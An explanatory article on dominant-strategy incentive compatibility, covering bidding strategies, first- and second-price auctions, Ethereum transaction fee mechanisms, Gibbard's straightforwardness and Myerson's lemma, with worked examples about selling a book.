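# Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility with a bidding strategy: the definition, the revelation principle, and why it is a strong property

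## Mechanisms, private valuations and bids

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write the rules of auctions, markets and elections when the designer does not know what the participants want. Rules are dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if every participant has a bid that serves them at least as well as any other bid would, whatever everybody else bids. If a function σ (sigma) gives that bid for each participant, the rules are DSIC with bidding strategy σ. The sale of a second-hand book illustrates most of the ideas behind this definition.

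A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the participants' bids into an outcome. The allocation rule decides who gets what, and the payment rule decides what each participant pays. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter by Nisan, shows why payments matter. If a seller gives a book away to whoever bids the highest figure, everyone gains by exaggerating, and the seller can no longer tell from the bids who wants the book most.

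### What a participant knows and what a participant submits

Ana wants to read the book and would pay at most $10 for it. That maximum is her valuation, usually written v. It is private because only Ana knows it and it does not depend on what anyone else knows. If she meant to resell the book instead, a rival dealer's opinion of its market price ought to change what she would pay, and the basic theory would not apply.

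Ana tries to maximize her utility, which is the value she receives minus the price she pays. If she gets the book at price p, her utility is v − p; if she does not get it and pays nothing, her utility is 0. Since she values the book at $10, her utility is $4 if she buys it for $6 and −$2 if she buys it for $12. At a price of $10, she is indifferent between buying it and not. Economists call this form of utility quasi-linear. It uses money as a common measure of what people want, which Nisan treats as an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many settings. The model also assumes that Ana does not care who gets the book if she doesn't, or how much they pay.

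A bid is the amount Ana submits, which may be equal to, lower than or higher than her valuation of $10. The rules use only the bids, so the seller can't distinguish between two people who submit the same bid, even if their valuations are very different.

A bidding strategy is a function σ that gives a recommended bid σ(v) for someone whose valuation is v. Economists call the strategy σ(v) = v truthful because each participant bids their own valuation. Tim Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, gives σ(v) = 0.75v as a plausible strategy for an auction in which winners pay what they bid. Under this strategy, Ana bids $7.50, and someone with a valuation of $8 bids $6. A strategy specifies a bid for every valuation a participant might have, including valuations that no actual participant has.

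The shape of σ matters less than the restriction that its only input is the bidder's own valuation. The formula can include facts that everyone can see before bidding, such as a listed price, because they are fixed by the time anyone chooses a bid, but it cannot include the other participants' bids, which the bidder does not know.

### Three ways to sell one book

Ben and Cleo want the book too. Ben's valuation is $8 and Cleo's is $3. The seller knows none of the three figures.

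**Posted price.** The seller prices the book at $6 before anyone arrives. A bid of $6 or more accepts that price, and a lower bid declines it. The buyer pays $6 however high the bid was. Cleo declines. Ana and Ben both accept, but there is only one copy, so something other than their bids has to decide who gets it, such as a coin toss or the order in which they arrived. Ana's utility is $4 if she gets the book, and Ben's is $2 if he does. To decide whether to accept, each of them needs to know only the price and their own valuation, not how many others want the book.

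In a **first-price auction**, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding your full valuation guarantees a utility of zero, because if you win, you pay exactly what the book is worth to you. Bidders therefore have a reason to bid less, but how much less depends on the other bids, which they can't see. If all three follow the three-quarters strategy, the bids are $7.50, $6 and $2.25, and Ana wins with a utility of $2.50. Had she known Ben's bid, she would have bid $6.01 and had a utility of $3.99. Ben could also have done better by bidding $7.51, since the book is worth $8 to him.

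Ana would therefore want to know the highest rival bid. In Roughgarden's example, a bidder with a valuation of 10 faces rivals who all bid three quarters of their valuations. If the highest rival valuation is 8, the best bid is 6.01, and if it is 10, the best bid is 7.51. Even a bidder who knows the rivals' strategy exactly cannot work out the best bid without knowing the highest rival valuation. Besides causing regret, a wrong guess can give the book to someone who values it less. If Ana had bid $5 in the hope of a larger gain, Ben would have won it at $6.

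Roughgarden compares the two ways of selling to shopping on Amazon and to buying a house in a competitive market. An Amazon shopper only has to decide whether they want the product at the listed price, while a house hunter has to guess what other people will offer and may later regret offering too much or too little.

In a **second-price auction**, bids are again sealed and the highest bidder again wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. William Vickrey (1961) proposed the design in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, and it helped him win the Nobel Prize, according to Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize*. If Ana, Ben and Cleo bid their valuations, Ana wins with her bid of $10 and pays Ben's $8, for a utility of $2. If Ben had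 bid $6, she would have paid $6.

She would like to know Ben's bid in advance, because she would then know what the book will cost. But this knowledge could never give her a reason to change her own bid, a result Nisan credits Vickrey with proving.

Vickrey anticipated the concern that sellers would lose money by collecting only the second-highest bid, and argued that the change might hurt them less than it first appears. In the book example, the seller receives $8 in the second-price auction and $7.50 in the first-price auction, because bidders who pay their own bids bid below their valuations. The comparison depends on how far below they bid. If the three bidders had bid nine tenths of their valuations in the first-price auction, the seller would have received $9.

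### How blockchains charge for transactions

Most of the worked examples in later sections come from blockchains. A blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Users submit transactions, which may be simple payments or instructions to run a program, and the ledger records them in batches called blocks. Each block has limited space, which Ethereum measures in gas, a unit of computational work. A plain transfer of money uses 21,000 units. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* reported a limit of 60 million units per block, with a proposed increase to as much as 200 million. Sixty million units is enough for about 2,850 plain transfers.

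For each block, a block producer (called a "miner" in older papers) chooses which of the waiting transactions to include. The transaction fee mechanism is the part of the protocol that specifies which transactions should go in and what their creators pay. The producer cannot alter the payment rule, which is written in code, but can depart from the allocation rule because it has the final say over the block's contents. When researchers ask whether such a mechanism is DSIC for users, they assume that the producer follows the allocation rule, and treat the producer's incentives to deviate as a separate problem.

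For years the usual design was a first-price auction. Each user attached a bid, the producer picked the highest-paying set of transactions that would fit, and every included user paid their own bid to the producer. *Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (2021) describes this as the standard choice since Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's inventor, first proposed it. Ethereum's users therefore had Ana's problem with every payment.

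Ethereum adopted the base-fee mechanism proposed in EIP-1559 on August 5, 2021. Every block has a minimum price per unit of gas, the base fee, which the protocol calculates from earlier blocks. Users pay this fee, and the protocol destroys the money instead of passing it to the block's producer. The ledger doesn't record the transactions that the price kept out, so the protocol uses the fullness of blocks to measure demand. The target is a half-full block. A full block raises the next base fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and anything in between changes it in proportion to the distance from the target. For example, a base fee of 5 becomes 5.625 after a full block and 4.375 after an empty one.

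The user offers a tip on top of the base fee and, unlike the base fee, the tip goes to the producer. The Ethereum project's page *Gas and fees* explains that without tips, a producer could leave out transactions or publish an empty block and lose nothing. The user also sets a cap on the total price per unit of gas. With base fee r, tip δ and cap c, a user whose transaction is included pays the smaller of r + δ and c for each unit of gas.

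Suppose the three book buyers are now Ethereum users with transactions of equal size, worth 10, 8 and 3 per unit of gas. The base fee is 5, and a tip of 1 covers the producer's small cost of including a transaction. Ana sets her cap at 10 and her tip at 1. She pays 6, of which the protocol destroys 5 and the producer keeps 1. Ben sets a cap of 8 and the same tip, and also pays 6. Cleo's cap of 3 is below the base fee, so her transaction is not included. While the block has room for both Ana and Ben, this works much like the $6 sticker on the book. When demand jumps and there is room for only one of them, the tips become bids in a first-price auction. Ana and Ben can each raise their tip to get ahead of the other, so both have to guess again how much to bid.

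*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) also analyses a variant without that contest, the tipless mechanism, in which the protocol fixes the tip and users submit only a cap. With a base fee of 5 and a fixed tip of 1, everyone whose cap is at least 6 is eligible and pays 6 if included. When the eligible transactions do not all fit, the producer should fill as much of the block as possible and break ties without regard to the caps. A user in a hurry therefore cannot outbid others within the rules.

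### Why the definition names a strategy

Suppose there is room in the block. Under the base-fee mechanism, Ana's cap of 10 and tip of 1 amount to an offer of 6 per unit of gas, and in the formal analysis that 6 is her bid. To bid her full valuation of 10, she would have to tip 5. She would then pay 10 for the same service and have a utility of zero. Cleo's valuation of 3 is below the going price, so she may as well bid 3 and stay out. The sensible bid for everyone is the smaller of 6 and their own valuation, or σ(v) = min{v, 6}. This recommendation is easy to follow, but it has Ana and Ben bidding less than their valuations.

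Many authors use "DSIC" only for mechanisms in which the truthful bid is the best one. Under that definition, the base-fee mechanism would fail even in a quiet period, when every user has an obvious best bid, only because that bid differs from the user's valuation. Roughgarden therefore allowed best bids other than the truthful one, explaining in a footnote that this made some mechanisms used in practice easier to describe. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) then included σ in the definition, as a function from a user's valuation to a recommended bid.

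It is still standard in this field to separate a user's valuation from their bid. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) starts from a block with a fixed number of places, a true value for each user, and a bid that the user submits with the transaction. The same distinction applies outside blockchains. The seller of the book could use any of these rules, and to choose among them would need to know whether a bidder who knows only their own valuation can choose a bid well. The rest of the theory addresses that question.

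## Writing down the condition

Bahrani and colleagues give a formal definition of DSIC for transaction fee mechanisms, and it carries over to other mechanisms almost unchanged. A mechanism is DSIC if there is a bidding strategy σ such that, for every participant i, every valuation v and every combination b₋ᵢ of the others' bids,

σ(v) ∈ argmax { uᵢ(b; v, b₋ᵢ) : b ∈ B }.

In words, the recommended bid is always among the bids that give i the highest utility she can get.

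### Reading the formula

The subscript −i means "everyone except i". If i is Ana, b₋ᵢ is the pair of bids that Ben and Cleo submit. B is the set of allowed bids, such as all whole numbers of cents, and b is any bid in B.

The expression uᵢ(b; v, b₋ᵢ) is i's utility if she bids b, her valuation is v and the others bid b₋ᵢ. When a single item is for sale, it equals

v · xᵢ(b, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(b, b₋ᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if i gets the item and 0 if she doesn't, and pᵢ is what she pays. Only the bids go into xᵢ and pᵢ.

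"Argmax" means the set of bids that reach the maximum, not the maximum itself. If a shop has plenty of copies of the book at $6, Ana's highest possible utility is $4, and the argmax is the set of all bids of $6 or more. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", so σ(10) can be any of those bids. In proofs, the same condition is often easier to write as an inequality: uᵢ(σ(v); v, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b; v, b₋ᵢ) for every b in B.

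The condition must hold for all bids by others, including foolish ones, such as $500 from Ben for a book worth $8 to him. Bahrani and colleagues also require σ(v) to be best for every private gain the block producer might make from a block and for every set of blocks the producer could build, because both can affect whether a transaction is included. Suppose the base fee is 5 and the producer would earn 3 on the side by including a certain trade. If the rules let the producer choose the most profitable block overall, a bid of 3 is enough, because the producer pays the missing 2 and still gains 1. A user who can't see that side income doesn't know whether to bid 5 or 3. The definition therefore needs a separate "for every" for anything that affects a bidder's outcome and that she can't see.

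This version uses the same strategy σ for all participants. Nisan gives each participant a separate strategy, which is necessary if the rules treat people differently, for example by giving Ben a discount.

### One bid for every case

The definition begins with "there is a σ" and only then covers every combination of the others' bids. Reversing that order gives the much weaker claim that for every combination of the others' bids, some bid is best. This is almost always true. If Ana has a finite list of possible bids, at least one of them must give her the highest utility. The claim can fail when bids may include any fraction of a cent. Against a rival bid of $6 in a first-price auction, $6.001 is better for Ana than $6.01, $6.0001 is better still, and so on without end.

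DSIC requires a single bid that is best against every combination of rival bids. Ana's valuation is $10. The table shows her utility, in dollars, for four of her possible bids and three possible values of the highest rival bid.

| Ana's bid | First-price, rival bids $4 | First-price, rival bids $6 | First-price, rival bids $8 | Second-price, rival bids $4 | Second-price, rival bids $6 | Second-price, rival bids $8 |
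|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| $7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| $9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Under first-price rules, the highest number is in the $5 row in the first column, the $7 row in the second, and the $9 row in the third, so no single bid is best in every column. Under second-price rules, the $10 row has the highest number in all three columns. The $9 row ties with it, but only because the table stops at a rival bid of $8. Against a rival bid of $9.50, Ana would lose the auction by bidding $9 and gain $0.50 by bidding $10.

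Bahrani and colleagues call DSIC "a strong property" because σ(v) depends only on what the bidder knows, while the set of best bids can change with things she doesn't know. Nisan remarks that a single action that is best whatever the other players do seems too good to be true, and that most games of this kind have none. Mechanism designers can sometimes obtain one because they choose the game's rules.

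### Ties

The inequality uses ≥ rather than >, so the recommended bid must never do worse than an alternative but need not ever do better. In their course slides *Dominant Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this very weak dominance. Strict dominance means doing better in every case. Weak dominance, as textbooks usually define it, means never doing worse and doing better in at least one case.

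No bidding strategy can be strictly dominant in an ordinary auction. If Ben bids $500, Ana gets nothing and pays nothing whether she bids $5 or $10, so neither bid is strictly better than the other in every case.

Textbook weak dominance is possible in a second-price auction. If Ana bids $7 instead of $10 and a rival bids $8, she gets 0 instead of $2. Bidding $13 would also leave her worse off than bidding $10 if a rival bid $12, because she would win at a $2 loss.

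A posted price, however, fails the textbook test. At a sticker price of $6, bids of $6, $7 and $10 all buy the book for $6, so none ever does better than the others. Excluding the mechanism that shoppers find easiest would be odd, which is a good reason to use the plain ≥. Nisan writes "(weakly) dominant" but uses the plain ≥ in the formula, so it helps to check an author's inequality as well as the wording.

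A mechanism can have several dominant strategies, because a strategy that ties with others still counts as dominant. In the tipless mechanism with a total price of 6, Ana can follow σ(v) = min{v, 6} and bid 6, or she can bid her full value of 10. Bahrani and colleagues point out that both strategies are dominant, and in this case both lead to the same outcome.

For given bids by the others, all of a bidder's dominant strategies give the same utility, but they can lead to different outcomes. Someone who values the book at exactly $6 gets zero utility whether they buy it at that price or not. A strategy with σ(6) = 6 and a strategy with σ(6) = 0 can therefore both be dominant, although the seller earns $6 from that person under the first and nothing under the second. We therefore have to specify the strategy when we make claims about revenue or about who gets what.

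### What σ may depend on

σ can depend on public facts that are fixed before the bidding, such as the base fee in min{v, 6}. Bahrani and colleagues treat each block separately, and the protocol may use a different mechanism with a different base fee for each one. σ is still a function of v alone, but the function differs from block to block. Roughgarden makes this dependence on public facts explicit in a related definition about side deals by writing the blockchain's history as a subscript on σ.

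The recommended bid can also depend on public facts about the participant. If users bid for a whole transaction instead of per unit of gas, the recommended bid becomes min{v, r · s}, where r is the base fee and s is the transaction's size, which is public. With a base fee of 5 and a valuation of 30, the recommended bid is 10 for a transaction of size 2 and 20 for one of size 4.

The bidding strategy σ cannot use the others' bids, even where they are visible. Blockchain transactions commonly wait in a public pool, so Ana could look up Ben's bid and offer slightly more. But if σ could use that information, it could return the best reply to the visible bids. The condition would then require only that every situation has some best bid, and the first-price auction and nearly every other mechanism would satisfy it. Such a σ would also be unreliable advice, since Ben can raise his bid after Ana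 has looked.

For the same reason, σ can't include a reserve price that depends on the current round of bids. If the seller announced that the reserve price would be the average of that round's bids, no bidder could calculate it before bidding.

### Chance, duplicate bids and dishonest sellers

Some mechanisms make random choices. If there is one copy at $6 and a coin toss decides between Ana and Ben, Ana's utility is either $4 or $0. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, use expected utility, which is $2 here. They average only over the mechanism's random choices. The others' bids can be anything, and the condition requires no assumption about how likely they are. Averaging over those bids too would give a weaker condition.

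Expected utility is a good guide only for bidders who don't mind risk, an assumption Bahrani and colleagues state for randomized mechanisms. Suppose Ana values a book at $10 in a second-price auction where the second-highest bid is $8, but the winner tosses a coin and pays either nothing or $16 instead of $8. The average payment is still $8, so bidding $10 remains best in expectation. But half the time Ana would pay $16, and if she hates losing money she may prefer not to bid. A stricter definition requires σ(v) to be a best bid however the coin lands. This auction doesn't meet that definition, because Ana would want to lose whenever the price is $16.

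The condition must also specify whether B includes submitting more than one bid. Chung and colleagues let a user who departs from the recommendation submit several, including fake bids with no real demand behind them. Suppose Ana accepts the $6 price under two names, so the seller draws the winner from three acceptances instead of two. Her chance of getting the book rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her expected utility rises from $2 to about $2.67. The sale, which is DSIC when everyone can bid only once, is therefore not DSIC when they can enter twice. Roughgarden avoids the issue by assuming that every waiting transaction has a different creator.

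The utilities in the formula are correct only if the operator follows the rules. In a second-price auction, a dishonest seller could see Ana's bid of $10 and submit a fake bid of $9.99. Ana would then pay almost her full bid, so she would have the same reason to bid less as in a first-price auction.

In Roughgarden's example, a block has room for three transactions. The three highest bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone included pays the lowest included bid. An honest producer collects 3 from each user, or 9 in total. A producer who replaces the lowest transaction with a fake one bidding 8 collects 8 from each of the two remaining users, or 16 in total.

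### Mechanisms that ignore the bids

A free raffle is DSIC. If the seller ignores the bids and draws a bidder's name at random, Ana's bid changes neither her chance of getting the book nor the price, which is zero. All bids are equally good, so every σ qualifies. Cleo, who values the book at $3, is as likely to get it as Ana.

Bahrani and colleagues describe a blockchain equivalent, in which nobody pays any fees and the producer publishes whichever block they privately like best. In a more extreme case from Roughgarden, the tipless mechanism's fixed tip is lower than the producer's cost of including a transaction. The mechanism then never includes any, and Roughgarden calls it "trivially DSIC". A designer therefore needs a goal besides DSIC, such as raising money or getting the book to the person who values it most. The second-price auction is attractive because it gives Ana both a dominant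 bid and the book.

### One idea under several names

Nisan uses "incentive compatible", "strategy-proof" and "truthful" interchangeably for mechanisms in which participants report their valuations and can never gain by reporting a false one. All three terms therefore require σ(v) = v, as does "DSIC" in its narrower sense. Like Roughgarden, Chung and colleagues accept any dominant σ. They call the property user incentive compatibility and use it alongside a similar condition for block producers. The two usages are closely related because a simple conversion turns any mechanism that is DSIC with some other σ into one where truthful bidding is dominant.

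Chung and colleagues call a mechanism "truthful" if its recommended bid is the bidder's valuation, whether or not anyone benefits from following the recommendation. A first-price auction whose rules recommend bidding your full valuation is truthful in this sense, but not DSIC with that strategy. They call any bid that follows the recommendation "honest", so in a quiet block under the base-fee mechanism, Ana bids honestly when she offers 6 for something worth 10 to her. Writing out σ, as in "DSIC with σ(v) = min{v, 6}", avoids the ambiguity of "truthful" and "honest".

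The distinction between a dominant action and an honest one is much older than blockchains. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied what he called game forms, which are rules that turn people's actions into an outcome but don't specify what those people want. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the definitions. An action is dominant for someone with given preferences if it gives them a result at least as good as any other action would, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant action, whatever their preferences.

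Gibbard's condition allows ties, as DSIC does, and it does not require the dominant action to be honest. The rules of a game form do not determine which action is honest. If the possible actions are raising your left hand and raising your right, neither is a lie until someone specifies what each hand stands for. To discuss manipulation, Gibbard therefore adds a function σₖ that gives the honest action for each set of preferences person k might have. In the proof that Vlek presents, σ instead denotes a function that picks a dominant action for each set of preferences, as it does in the definition of DSIC.

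Gibbard's later papers use separate terms for the two ideas. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) uses "strategy-proof" for schemes in which people submit rankings and nobody can gain by misrepresenting their own. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) applies "straightforward" to game forms with lotteries as outcomes, where it again means that every player always has a dominant strategy. "DSIC with some σ" corresponds to "straightforward", and "DSIC with σ(v) = v" corresponds to "strategy-proof".

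Gibbard's condition is harder to meet than DSIC because it covers every way of ranking the outcomes, while DSIC covers only people who want the item for themselves and care about their own payment. Suppose Cleo enjoyed watching Ana overpay. In a second-price auction, she would want to bid just under Ana's bid, which she would have to guess.

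## Proving or refuting that a bidding strategy is dominant

The condition covers every valuation and every combination of rival bids, which is too many cases to check one by one. We can instead hold the rival bids fixed without assuming anything about their values, so that any conclusion applies whatever the rivals bid.

1. Choose a bidder and fix everyone else's bids at arbitrary levels.
2. Find the threshold that this bidder has to reach in order to win, and the price of winning.
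3. Separate the valuations above that price from the valuations below it.
4. Check that σ(v) does at least as well as every other bid in both groups, and also when the valuation equals the price.

Fixing the bids does not mean that the bidder can see them, so σ(v) must stay the same when they change.

### The second-price auction

We claim that σ(v) = v is dominant. Let p be the highest rival bid. If Ana bids more than p, she wins and pays p. If she bids less, she loses and pays nothing. So p is both the bid she must beat and the price she pays if she wins, and she can't influence it.

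Suppose Ana values a book at $10 and the highest rival bid is Ben's $8. Any bid above $8 gives her a utility of $2 and any bid below $8 gives her zero, so her truthful bid of $10 earns the most she can get. If Ben bids $12 instead, any bid above $12 wins the book at a loss of $2 and any bid below $12 gives her zero. Her truthful bid loses the auction and gives her zero, which is the best she can do.

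The same argument works for any value v and highest rival bid p. If v > p, Ana can get at most v − p, and she gets it by bidding v, which wins. If v < p, she can get at most zero, and she gets it by bidding v, which loses. If v = p, winning and losing are both worth zero, so every bid is best. A truthful bid can tie with the highest rival bid only in this last case, so the proof works for any tie-breaking rule.

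The proof also covers sales of several identical items to people who each want one. Gafni and Yaish (2022), in *Discrete & Bayesian Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, define a uniform-price auction in which the highest bidders win and all pay the highest rejected bid. If two copies of the book are for sale and Ana's rivals bid $8 and $3, she has to beat $3 to win a copy, and she pays $3 if she wins. The rest of the proof is the same.

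Computers can check proofs like this one. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a version of Vickrey's theorem for Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical step. The main file has 185 lines, and the supporting files bring the total to 404. Harder auctions take more work. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library that researchers built with AI assistance for the proof checker Lean, contains a truthfulness theorem for a greedy auction of bundles of items. That theorem and the other results from the same paper take 7,582 lines.

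### A dominant strategy that is not truthful

The procedure also works for bidding strategies other than σ(v) = v. Roughgarden uses it to prove that the tipless mechanism is DSIC with σ(v) = min{v, r + δ}, where r is the base fee and δ is the fixed tip.

Let r = 20 and δ = 2, so a place in the block costs 22 per unit of gas. A bid below 22 is ineligible, and the protocol treats any higher bid as 22. The threshold and the price are again equal, but this time the protocol sets them before anyone bids.

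If the block has room, a user with a valuation of 30 gets a utility of 30 − 22 = 8 from the recommended bid of 22. A higher bid gives the same 8, and a lower one gives zero. A user with a valuation of 15 should bid 15, which keeps the transaction out of the block and gives zero. Any other bid below 22 does the same, and a bid of 22 or more gives 15 − 22 = −7. If the valuation is exactly 22, every bid gives zero. These figures are per unit of gas, and multiplying them by the transaction's size does not change which bid is best.

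The proof must also cover full blocks, because the definition has no exception for busy periods. Suppose two places are left, two other users are eligible, and the producer chooses among the eligible bids at random. Any eligible bid has a 2/3 chance of getting in. The user with a valuation of 30 expects 2/3 × 8, or about 5.33, from bidding 22, and a higher bid does not improve the odds. The user with a valuation of 15 would expect 2/3 × (−7), or about −4.67, from bidding 22, and still does better by staying out. The producer could instead use a fixed order. If that order puts the user with a valuation of 30 last, that user gets zero from every bid, so 22 is still among the best.

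The proof depends on the producer ignoring the caps when there are too many eligible transactions. If the highest caps went first while everyone still paid 22, a user who bid 22 could lose a place to someone with a cap of 23 and win it back with a cap of 24 at no extra cost. Everyone would then want to name a higher cap than everyone else, and any bid could be topped. The ordinary base-fee mechanism lets users compete through their tips, so its guarantee needs extra conditions.

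### Why the proofs work

Once the others' bids are fixed, the results a bidder can get by changing her own bid form a menu. When Ben bids $8 in the second-price auction, Ana's menu is no book for $0 or the book for $8. In the tipless mechanism, the user's menu is no place for 0 or a place for 22. If the block is full, the second option becomes a 2/3 chance of a place, and the user pays 22 only if she gets it.

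In both mechanisms, the others' bids create a menu, and the bidder's own bid selects a line from it without affecting the prices. A strategy is dominant if it selects the bidder's favourite line from every menu the others' bids could create.

Nisan proves that truthful bidding is dominant if and only if the price of each outcome is independent of the bidder's own report and the mechanism always gives the bidder the outcome with the highest value minus price. Suppose the price did depend on the report, and two of Ana's possible reports would both win the book, one for $8 and one for $7. If her true valuation were the report that wins at $8, she would submit the other one instead. Similarly, if the mechanism gave Ana an outcome when she would prefer another at its price, she would submit whatever report led to the better one.

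*BundleFlow* (2025), which uses neural networks to design auctions for bundles of goods, traces these two conditions to work by Hammond in 1979. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) calls the result the taxation principle. The principle is still a standard way to prove that a new design is DSIC. *DiffAuction* (2026), which sells advertisers a presence in AI-generated images, uses it in a proof of only a few lines. A false report can change which arrangement of advertisements the mechanism selects but not the price of any arrangement, and the truthful report already selects the advertiser's favourite.

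When σ is not truthful, the price of an outcome has to be independent of the bid only among bids that σ recommends. In a quiet block under the base-fee mechanism, a user who tips 5 instead of 1 pays 4 more for the same place. This doesn't prevent σ from being dominant, because σ never recommends tipping 5. But if σ recommended two bids that bought the same outcome at different prices, a user whose recommended bid was the more expensive one would gain by making the cheaper bid.

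The first-price auction also gives Ana a menu, with one option for each winning bid, but she can't tell which option is cheapest without knowing Ben's bid.

Designers can also use menus to create mechanisms, such as one whose price responds to demand in the current round. Lavi, Sattath and Zohar (2017), in *Redesigning Bitcoin's fee market*, consider an auction that splits the bids into two groups at random, calculates the single price that would raise the most money from each group, and charges that price to the other group. Suppose the bids are 10 and 3 in one group and 8 and 7 in the other. The best price for the first group is 10, since one sale at 10 raises more than two at 3. For the second group it is 7, since two sales at 7 raise more than one at 8. The user who bid 10 therefore gets in for 7, and nobody else gets in. The user who bid 8 faces a price of 10 and can't lower it by bidding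 less, because that bid affects only the other group's price. Lavi and colleagues warn that users might still split their transactions, and that a block producer might gain by adding or leaving out bids.

A designer who starts from menus has to make sure that when all bidders get their favourite lines, no item goes to more people than there are copies. *GemNet* (2024), another system that designs auctions with neural networks, calls this requirement menu compatibility. The posted price of $6 fails it because Ana and Ben both chose the only copy. The second-price auction meets it by giving them different menus. Ana can have the book for Ben's bid of $8 and Ben can have it for Ana's bid of $10, so only Ana wants to buy.

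### Myerson's lemma

There is a shortcut when a single number describes what a bidder wants, as in the sale of one book. It comes from a 1981 paper by the economist Roger Myerson. Fix the others' bids, and let x(b) be Ana's chance of winning if she bids b and p(b) her expected payment. Assume that a bid of zero costs nothing. Truthful bidding is dominant if and only if both of these conditions hold for every bidder and every combination of rival bids:

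- x(b) never falls as b rises;
- p(b) = b · x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt.

The integral is the area under the graph of the winning chance from zero up to the bid. When the rules involve no randomness, x jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the formula reduces to what Chung and colleagues describe as the minimal price that gets the bid confirmed. In the second-price auction where Ben bids $8, x is 0 below $8 and 1 above it, so Ana, who bids $10, pays 10 × 1 − (10 − 8) = $8.

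The formula is more useful when chance is involved. Suppose the seller tosses a coin before a second-price auction and excludes Ben if it lands heads. Ben has bid $8 and Cleo $3. Ana's chance of winning is 0 if she bids below $3, 1/2 if she bids between $3 and $8, and 1 if she bids above $8. The area under the graph of this chance, up to her bid of $10, is (8 − 3) × 1/2 + (10 − 8) × 1 = 4.5, so her expected payment should be 10 − 4.5 = $5.50. This matches the auction, in which she pays Cleo's $3 half the time and Ben's $8 the other half.

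Equivalently, a bidder pays for each increase in her chance of winning at a rate equal to the bid where that increase occurs. Ana's chance rises from 0 to 1/2 at a bid of $3, which adds $1.50 to her payment, and from 1/2 to 1 at a bid of $8, which adds $4.

The lemma follows from two inequalities. Take two valuations v and w, with v smaller than w. Someone with valuation v must not gain by bidding w, and someone with valuation w must not gain by bidding v. Writing out both requirements and rearranging gives

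v · [x(w) − x(v)] ≤ p(w) − p(v) ≤ w · [x(w) − x(v)].

Since v is smaller than w, the left side is no larger than the right side only if x(w) is at least x(v), which is the first condition. As w approaches v, the two sides force the extra payment toward v times the extra chance of winning. Adding up these small payments gives the formula.

In the coin-toss auction, raising the bid from $6 to $10 raises the chance of winning by 1/2 and the expected payment from $1.50 to $5.50. The $4 increase lies between 6 × 1/2 = $3 and 10 × 1/2 = $5, as dominance requires.

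The two conditions are quick tests of whether a mechanism is truthful. An auction that sells to the second-highest of three bidders fails the first condition, because Ana could lose the book by bidding more, and no payment rule can make that auction truthful. An auction fails the second condition if a winner has to beat $8 but pays $9, because someone who values the book at $8.50 would win at a loss by bidding truthfully. It also fails if the winner pays $7, because someone who values the book at $7.50 would lose the auction by bidding truthfully but could gain $0.50 by bidding $9.

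When bidders have separate values for many outcomes, the corresponding condition is weak monotonicity. If a change in Ana's report moves the outcome from a to b, her reported value for b must not have fallen relative to her reported value for a. Nisan shows that every truthful mechanism satisfies this condition. Conversely, if the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible, weak monotonicity guarantees that some payments make the mechanism truthful.

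### Apply the test to valuations, not to raw bids

Myerson's lemma is about truthful mechanisms, so it can give the wrong answer when applied to the bids of a mechanism whose bidding strategy σ is not truthful. Suppose the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. If Ben bids $4, Ana needs to bid just over $4 to win, but she would pay $8. That is twice the payment given by the lemma's formula for these bids, so the auction seems to fail the test.

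But the auction is DSIC with σ(v) = v/2. If the highest rival bid is q, winning costs 2q, so Ana wants to win exactly when her valuation v is more than 2q. A bid of v/2 wins in exactly those cases. She should therefore bid $5, and Ben's bid of $4 was right for a valuation of $8.

The correct test treats the winning chance and the payment of a bidder who bids σ(v) as functions of her valuation v. With Ben's bid at $4, Ana wins if her valuation is above $8, and she pays $8, so both conditions hold. The argument with two inequalities works here too, because a bidder with valuation v must not gain by bidding σ(w) instead. If σ is dominant, the winning chance therefore never falls as the valuation rises. It may still fall as the raw bid rises, because a dominant σ can reverse the order of the bids.

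### Refuting one strategy or all of them

One counterexample is enough to show that a particular σ is not dominant. For example, if a user with a valuation of 28 follows the three-quarters strategy in the tipless mechanism at a price of 22, they bid 21 and miss out on a gain of 6. The mechanism is still DSIC because another strategy is dominant.

To show that a mechanism isn't DSIC, you have to rule out every σ. It is enough to find one valuation v and two combinations of rival bids such that no bid is best against both. Since σ must assign a single bid to v whatever the rivals bid, no choice of σ(v) is then optimal in both cases, so no σ is dominant.

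Showing that no bid is dominant sometimes takes more than two combinations of the other bidders' bids. If the best bids are 1 or 2 against one combination, 2 or 3 against another, and 1 or 3 against a third, any two combinations share a best bid, but no bid is best against all three. So if two combinations share a best bid, it may be worth trying a third.

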